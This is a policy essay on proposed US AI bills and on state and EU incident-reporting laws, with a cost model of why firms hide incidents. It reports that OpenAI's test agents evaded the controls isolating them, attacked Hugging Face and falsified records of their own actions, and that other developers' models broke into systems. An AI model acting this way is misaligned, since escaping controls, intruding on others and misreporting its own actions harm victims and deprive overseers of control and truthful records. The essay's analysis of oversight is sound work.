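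In early September, however, US officials at a meeting of the G20 group of major economies urged members not to regulate AI heavily, Sabin reports. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, before the incidents. Australia's parliament questioned OpenAI about one of them, the Medicare intrusion.

### The case against acting quickly

Legislators who write rules soon after an accident may aim them at the wrong problem. OpenAI did not learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended. A kill switch would not have stopped the attack, because nobody at OpenAI knew it was happening. The MONITOR Act's central requirement, approval before release, comes too late to prevent an attack while a developer is still testing a model. The Stop Rogue AI Act's standards are for organizations that use agents and might not cover a developer's test environment, although with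 better identification of agents, Hugging Face could have learned sooner whose agents had attacked it.

The SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators address the problem more directly. OpenAI's staff missed the significance of the early warning signs, but an outside evaluator looking at the same logs might have recognized it if their job included watching training runs as well as testing finished models.

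Liability avoids some of this difficulty, because legislators do not need to predict how the next break-in will happen. A company that must pay for its agents' hacking has a reason to prevent it by whatever method works. But the threat of prosecution also discourages companies from admitting incidents. Victims do not always notice an intrusion, so a company that finds one in its own logs might keep quiet. A liability law would probably need to be paired with a duty to report, with heavier penalties for concealing a break-in than for the break-in itself.

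A short delay can also improve a bill. Trahan and Obernolte answered Public Knowledge's main objection and won its support in the seven weeks between their June draft and the bill they introduced.

Another objection is that large companies will shape the rules to suit themselves. On September 9, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, announced that the company was asking Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, and it emailed congressional offices the same day. Newsweek quotes Thomas Massie, a departing Republican representative from Kentucky, predicting that Congress will never "bite the hand that feeds it". He argued that technology executives write the laws meant to regulate them and fund the politicians who pass them.

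Capture is a more convincing objection to the July version of the FRONTIER Act than to the December bills. The July bill offered developers a single national standard as one of its main benefits, whereas the December bills would leave them subject to stronger state laws as well. If large developers still support the December bills, that will be better evidence of sincerity than their support for regulation in general.

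Republican leaders' most direct argument was competition with China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could choose to slow down on their own, but that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead. This argument applies mainly to proposals to stop or slow development, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a pause and the SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth. It is a weaker reason to reject audits or incident reports, which take some staff time but don't prevent a company from training its next model.

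Amodei argues that democracies can slow down if they also slow China by restricting chip exports and protecting their laboratories from theft. That depends on the restrictions working. In the first week of December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive about the diversion of the company's chips to China.

### Attention, proposals and votes

Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that the two chambers had dozens of AI bills by mid-September, some meant to help the industry grow. But several senators said Republicans hardly discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch on September 15. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, told Roll Call that he saw no solution close to a vote.

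House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. That week, the House did pass a bill that would require state regulators to consider making data centers pay the full cost of the new power they need. Higher electricity bills are a familiar complaint, and members could address them without deciding who should control frontier AI. The House then recessed for six weeks, until after the election.

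The White House offered an alternative to legislation. On September 29, Trump met AI executives and signed a voluntary accord with six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

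The accord may still have more effect in the short term than anything in Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group called the SI Force set a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors. None of the bills could impose the same duty until months or years later. But a president can drop a voluntary arrangement at will, and opponents of a law can cite the arrangement to argue that a law is unnecessary.

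In Kingdon's terms, the problem and the proposals were in place by December, but the politics were not. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that had not passed by the time the new Congress met in January. Democratic control will make hearings and a House vote much more likely. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. Trump called the danger from AI a "hoax" in September. The three December bills had only one Republican sponsor among them, for the SAFE AI Act.

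Two developments could make these bills easier to pass. Hashim and colleagues observe that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the administration's current approach to releasing models, which might make it acceptable to some Republicans. Hawley made a similar case for his own bill, saying that the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it". In the House, Beyer, Moran and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, are starting an AI safety caucus, which would give members of both parties a place to negotiate.

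If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, the government could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If the act passed in January 2027, those measures would begin in the summer of 2028. If Congress took as long to act as it did after Bhopal and the first 737 MAX crash, they would begin between November 2029 and March 2030.

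## How reporting rules decide which incidents become public

Congress had passed none of the federal AI bills by December 2026, so disclosing most incidents is still voluntary for American developers. Developers have more reason to keep quiet if they see customers, journalists and legislators punish firms for coming forward, and more reason to disclose if they see firms punished for hiding incidents. Reactions to past disclosures therefore affect which new incidents become public, and the known incidents are not a random sample of those that happened.

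### When hiding stops paying

A firm that hides several incidents takes a bigger risk than a firm that hides one, because a single leak can lead investigators to the rest. Suppose disclosure costs a firm 10 per incident, in millions of dollars or any other unit. Each hidden incident has a 20 percent chance of leaking, independently of the others, and any leak exposes all of them at a cost of 16 each. The expected cost of hiding n incidents is:

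(1 − 0.8^n) × 16 × n

A firm loses 3.2 on average if it hides one incident and 10 if it discloses it. With five incidents, the chance of at least one leak is 67 percent, so the firm loses about 53.8 on average by hiding them and 50 by disclosing them. A firm that cares only about its own losses will hide up to four incidents but disclose five.

The table shows how this turning point moves when one assumption changes. All of the figures are invented.

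| Assumption changed | Disclosure is cheaper from |
|---|---|
| None | 5 incidents |
| Disclosure costs 14, because people punish candor | 10 incidents |
| Disclosure costs 5, because people give credit for candor | 2 incidents |
| Exposure costs 12, because people hardly punish concealment | 9 incidents |
| Exposure costs 10, the same as disclosure | Never |
| Exposure costs 60, because concealment brings a heavy fine | 1 incident |
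| Each hidden incident has a 40 percent chance of leaking | 2 incidents |

These decisions distort what the public sees. Suppose ten developers have one incident each and an eleventh has five. Under the original assumptions, the ten stay silent, and on average two of their incidents leak. The eleventh discloses all five, so it accounts for about 70 percent of the public incidents despite having had only a third of the total. If people then punish it so severely that disclosure costs 14, it will hide its next five. The average number of public incidents falls from 7 to about 5.4, and the industry appears safer even though the number of actual incidents is the same.

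A firm can also disclose some incidents and hide others. With five incidents, disclosing three and hiding two costs about 41.5, less than disclosing all five or hiding all five. A leak may do more damage than assumed here, because people who learn that a firm hid an incident may stop believing its earlier disclosures. If a leak raises the cost of every disclosed incident to 16 as well, full disclosure becomes the cheapest choice once each hidden incident has more than a 25 percent chance of leaking.

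In practice incidents happen one at a time, so a firm may already have hidden four when the fifth occurs. Disclosing all five would mean admitting to the concealment. If that raises the firm's loss from each old incident to 12, full disclosure brings a total loss of 58, and hiding once again brings a smaller one. Firms that start by hiding incidents can therefore have reason to keep hiding them, which is an argument for a short amnesty on old incidents when a reporting law begins.

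Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, found that firms' shares fell by about 3.6 percent in the month when outsiders discovered an attack that the firm had withheld, compared with 0.7 percent for attacks that firms disclosed. Part of the gap reflects severity, because managers tended to withhold the worse attacks. The researchers estimated that managers disclosed an attack when investors already thought there was about a 40 percent chance that one had happened.

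### What the state laws require

Reporting laws change this calculation by adding a penalty for silence. The only American law on frontier AI incidents already in force is California's, which took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
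- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

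The developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

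The public can't obtain these reports through records requests. The office may share them with the governor, the legislature and other agencies, though CalMatters (2025) notes that companies' trade secrets may be redacted. Beginning January 1, 2027, the office must produce a yearly summary that combines the incidents without naming anyone.

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's law more closely. From January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

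Illinois followed with its own law in early July 2026, about ten days before Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes the law as the first in any state to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers. The bill legislators passed gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 hours when people are in imminent danger, according to Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that incident reporting becomes mandatory in January 2027 and audits a year later.

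| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | State government | AI Office |
| Highest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

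The figures for the Illinois fines come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, and those for the European fines from the same law firm's *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*. The American fines are small for companies of this size. California's maximum fine is less than the lowest estimate of the value of the computing time OpenAI used to search its logs. A fine may still matter if a public finding that the company broke the law harms it more than the payment.

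Employees and contractors can also leak incidents, but SB 53 adds protection against retaliation only for employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that firms hired to evaluate models get no such protection. Staff at Irregular, the contractor involved in break-ins by four developers' models, could therefore put their company's business at risk by reporting a break-in.

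### Why the Hugging Face breach did not count

California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Nobody stole a model's weights, nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The laws in New York and Illinois had not yet taken effect.

The closest category was deception. OpenAI's agents had evaded the controls meant to isolate them, and some had falsified the records of their own actions. The exemption for tests designed to provoke deception may not have applied, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability. But OpenAI could argue that the episode did not show a materially increased risk of a catastrophe. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* objects that developers can't judge this with confidence.

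SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and LawAI says public data do not show whether the unreleased model mainly responsible for the breach passed that threshold.

Booth quotes Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a think tank that studies AI law, as saying that under the state laws "only the most grievous incidents will actually be reported". Booth describes the threshold as 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. California's threshold is a little lower, because a loss of control that injures one person is enough, but none of the known 2026 cases injured anyone.

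Earlier drafts would have covered more incidents. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a California state senator, had sponsored a stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Pho reports that Wiener thinks Newsom should have chosen the earlier bill. Legislators also narrowed SB 53 before passing it. The San Francisco Public Press found that a July 2025 draft required companies to report the theft of model weights if it could create a safety risk. A September 5 amendment limited this to thefts that caused injury or death. Legislators also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and dropped independent audits. Wiener's staff declined to say who had asked for the changes.

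Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, said the version the legislature passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the breach. He blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the weaker final version and wrote that "the law shouldn't give them a choice" about disclosure. The legislature's version covered events such as a model acting without a user's request, if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Bores is probably right that the breach met this test, but OpenAI could have disputed it, because the test also relied on a judgment about future risk.

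### The case for a high threshold

If a law covers too much, officials may miss a serious report among thousands of trivial ones. Anthropic's search of its logs produced 9.2 million flags but found only four break-ins, so a duty to report every flag would be useless. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists how to sort incident information as one of the main choices California faces in carrying out SB 53. An opponent of the bill, quoted in Kiowa County Press' *California, New York could become first states to enact laws*, complained that its vague reporting duties would add to companies' work without improving safety enough. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* says even a narrow duty may become a formality.

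These arguments work better against vague rules than against low thresholds. "A model entered another organization's system without permission" is a clear test, and investigators had confirmed only about a dozen such cases by late September. Companies would sometimes need time to find out whether an entry had happened, but they could send a short first report and complete it later.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The change would apply to conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose confidential information. That would have included the Hugging Face breach, but probably not the model that left OpenAI's sandbox and posted to GitHub, since no report suggests that it threatened anyone's confidential data. OpenAI once opposed the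 law and may have changed its mind, and a firm that has already disclosed its incidents also has an interest in making its rivals disclose theirs.

In September, Newsom issued California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which told state agencies to recommend changes to existing law, including a new definition of critical safety incidents. LawAI proposed that developers report whenever a model carries out a cyberattack autonomously or escapes the developer's controls, whether or not harm results. The proposal would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, whatever their size, and let the state demand records and testimony. It would also require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that companies couldn't avoid reporting by not looking for them.

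### The European duty

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the European Union's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of these models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the regulator, not to the public.

It is unclear whether the act alone required OpenAI to report the breach. The act counts an incident as serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Only the last plausibly fits, but LawAI explains that "property" here seems to mean physical objects, and the breach damaged nothing physical.

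The European Commission has tried to close this gap. Under both its guidelines and the code of practice, a voluntary agreement that OpenAI signed, serious incidents include serious cybersecurity breaches. The code gives developers five days to report such a breach, two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. Neither document binds a court. The Commission gained the power to fine developers only in August 2026, after the breach.

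The act also applies mainly to models that companies have put on the European market, so a similar attack by unreleased models alone might not have to be reported. An unreleased model was behind most of this attack, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9, also took part.

OpenAI did not report the attack on RubyGems to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported the Medicare intrusion. It may have concluded that the law did not require it to. Regulators learned of one incident but not of another two months earlier, so the European reporting duty also produced a selected sample of incidents.

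LawAI suggests that the EU encourage more reporting by treating firms that report everything as acting in good faith. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission already says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That does little to reassure a company worried about its customers or lawsuits, because the facts in the report may still be damaging.

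### Confidential reports in aviation

LawAI uses aviation as its model for incident reporting. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same accident and told their own company, but the warning never reached other airlines. The FAA set up a reporting program the next year. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the reports.

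Pilots, controllers and mechanics can send NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System an account of a mistake or a dangerous situation. Analysts read it, call the reporter if they need more detail, and remove details that could identify anyone involved. They warn the FAA and airlines about urgent hazards and publish many of the anonymous accounts in a database anyone can search. In return, the FAA won't fine or suspend someone for an accidental violation if that person reported it within ten days and meets a few other conditions. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

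NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected more than two million reports. No controlled study shows how many accidents it has prevented, and NASA warns that the reports can't show how often problems happen, because people choose whether to send them. That choice depends on the chance of being caught. *The Impact of Computer Surveillance on Air Safety Reporting* (Tamuz, 1987) found that people sent in more reports after the FAA installed software that automatically detected certain errors.

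This system would be harder to copy for AI. Removing a name and a flight number usually protects the person reporting because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. With only a few frontier developers, an account of 700 agents attacking a company would identify OpenAI even without its name. The FAA also protects individuals who make mistakes, whereas an AI law would protect companies that may have saved money by testing carelessly.

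Confidentiality may not be enough to persuade a company to report an incident. In the model above, a company that hides one incident loses 3.2 on average. Suppose that an incident reported confidentially still has a 20 percent chance of leaking, and that the company then loses only 10 because it did not hide anything from the regulator. The risk of a leak adds an average loss of 2, so reporting is better for the company only if the other expected losses from reporting, including lawyers' time and the risk of an investigation, total less than 1.2. Without a penalty for silence, many single incidents would still go unreported.

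### What public reports have achieved

State data breach laws require companies to notify people whose information was lost. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) compared states before and after they adopted such laws, using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. The laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1 percent. At most about 35 percent of known identity thefts came from breaches, so the reduction in all identity theft would be no more than about 2 percent. Victims can protect themselves only after they receive a notice, and many do nothing.

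State breach-notification laws usually cover names combined with details such as Social Security or bank account numbers, so they miss many AI incidents. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* mentions that OpenAI's agents leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users. A typical state law would not clearly require notice of that leak.

The Toxics Release Inventory produced a stronger reaction. Congress created this public register of factories' chemical emissions in the right-to-know law it passed after Bhopal. Hamilton (1995) found in *Pollution as News* that the companies on the list lost an average of $4.1 million in share value on the day the government first released the figures in June 1989. Journalists were also more likely to write about companies with higher emissions. Konar and Cohen (1997) found in *Information As Regulation* that the companies whose shares fell most later cut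 their emissions more than others in their industries.

But companies estimate their own emissions for the register. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared companies' reports with air monitor readings. For some chemicals, including lead, reported emissions fell much more than measured pollution. Public pressure can lower reported emissions more than actual pollution, especially when nobody checks the reports.

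The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted a cyber disclosure rule in 2023. A listed company must publicly report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The rule protects shareholders, not the victims of a company's models. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares in 2026. Google's parent company did, but three intrusions that retrieved no information would hardly matter to investors in a company that large.

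| System | Who sees the reports | Main reason to report | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's aviation system | NASA, then the public without names | Protection from penalties | Can't measure how often errors happen |
| Data breach laws | People affected, often state officials | Penalties for silence | Many people ignore the notices |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Everyone | Legal duty | Companies estimate their own figures |
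| SEC cyber rule | Everyone | Legal duty to investors | Covers only what matters to shareholders |

### Learning or accountability

Confidential reporting systems are best at collecting many small warnings. An engineer who nearly let an AI agent onto the open internet will describe the mistake more frankly if the account won't appear in the news or in a lawsuit. But confidentiality also means that customers can't identify and avoid careless developers, and voters can't tell whether the regulator is doing its job.

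In aviation, crews can report near misses to NASA in confidence, while the NTSB investigates accidents and publishes its findings. An AI law could divide incidents in the same way. If an agent tried to leave its sandbox and failed, the developer would report it confidentially. If a model broke into someone else's system, the developer would have to tell the victim at once and the public soon afterward, with a short delay if publishing would help other attackers. After a discussion in Washington about the incidents, Arnold told LawAI that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory ones, backed by the power to investigate.

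California's current law does a poor job of informing both the public and other developers. The public gets no individual reports, and LawAI notes that the state can't share them with other developers exposed to the same failure. When Anthropic found the open connections in Irregular's tests in July, Meta, Google and OpenAI needed to know quickly. With a confidential alert, they could have learned within a day instead of waiting for Anthropic's public post, which came a week after it began its review.

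### When a firm that counts more looks less safe

Public incident counts can make the firms that look hardest for problems appear less safe. Suppose one developer has 20 incidents in a year and detects 90 percent of them, while another has 40 and detects 25 percent. If both report every incident they detect, the first reports 18 and the second reports 10. A customer who compares only these totals would conclude that the second developer is safer, even though it had twice as many incidents.

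Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, studied medication errors in eight hospital nursing units and expected well-led teams to make fewer. The well-led units had higher recorded error rates. Interviews suggested that nurses there felt freer to admit mistakes, so more of the mistakes came to light. Eight units are too few to settle how much of the difference came from reporting, but the results show how ranking units by recorded errors could reward the wrong managers.

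The same problem affects any ranking of AI developers by the incidents of 2026. Anthropic has acknowledged four break-ins and Meta one, but Anthropic described its search in detail, whereas Meta's early statement was brief. The difference in counts is therefore poor evidence that Meta's tests were safer. Ranking developers this way may also discourage other companies from searching as thoroughly.

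Regulators could reduce this penalty by requiring every developer to search the same kinds of records over the same period, and by having outsiders test the search. For example, an auditor could plant a few artificial break-ins in the logs and count how many the company finds. If the first developer found 18 of 20 planted cases and the second found 5 of 20, readers could divide each company's reported incidents by its detection rate to estimate true totals of about 20 and 40. These estimates would be rough, because real incidents may be harder to find than planted ones.

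California's first yearly summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary will leave out developers' names, so it can't make a candid developer look worse than a secretive one or show which developer has the most incidents. Under the current definition, it may include few or none of the break-ins that became public in 2026.
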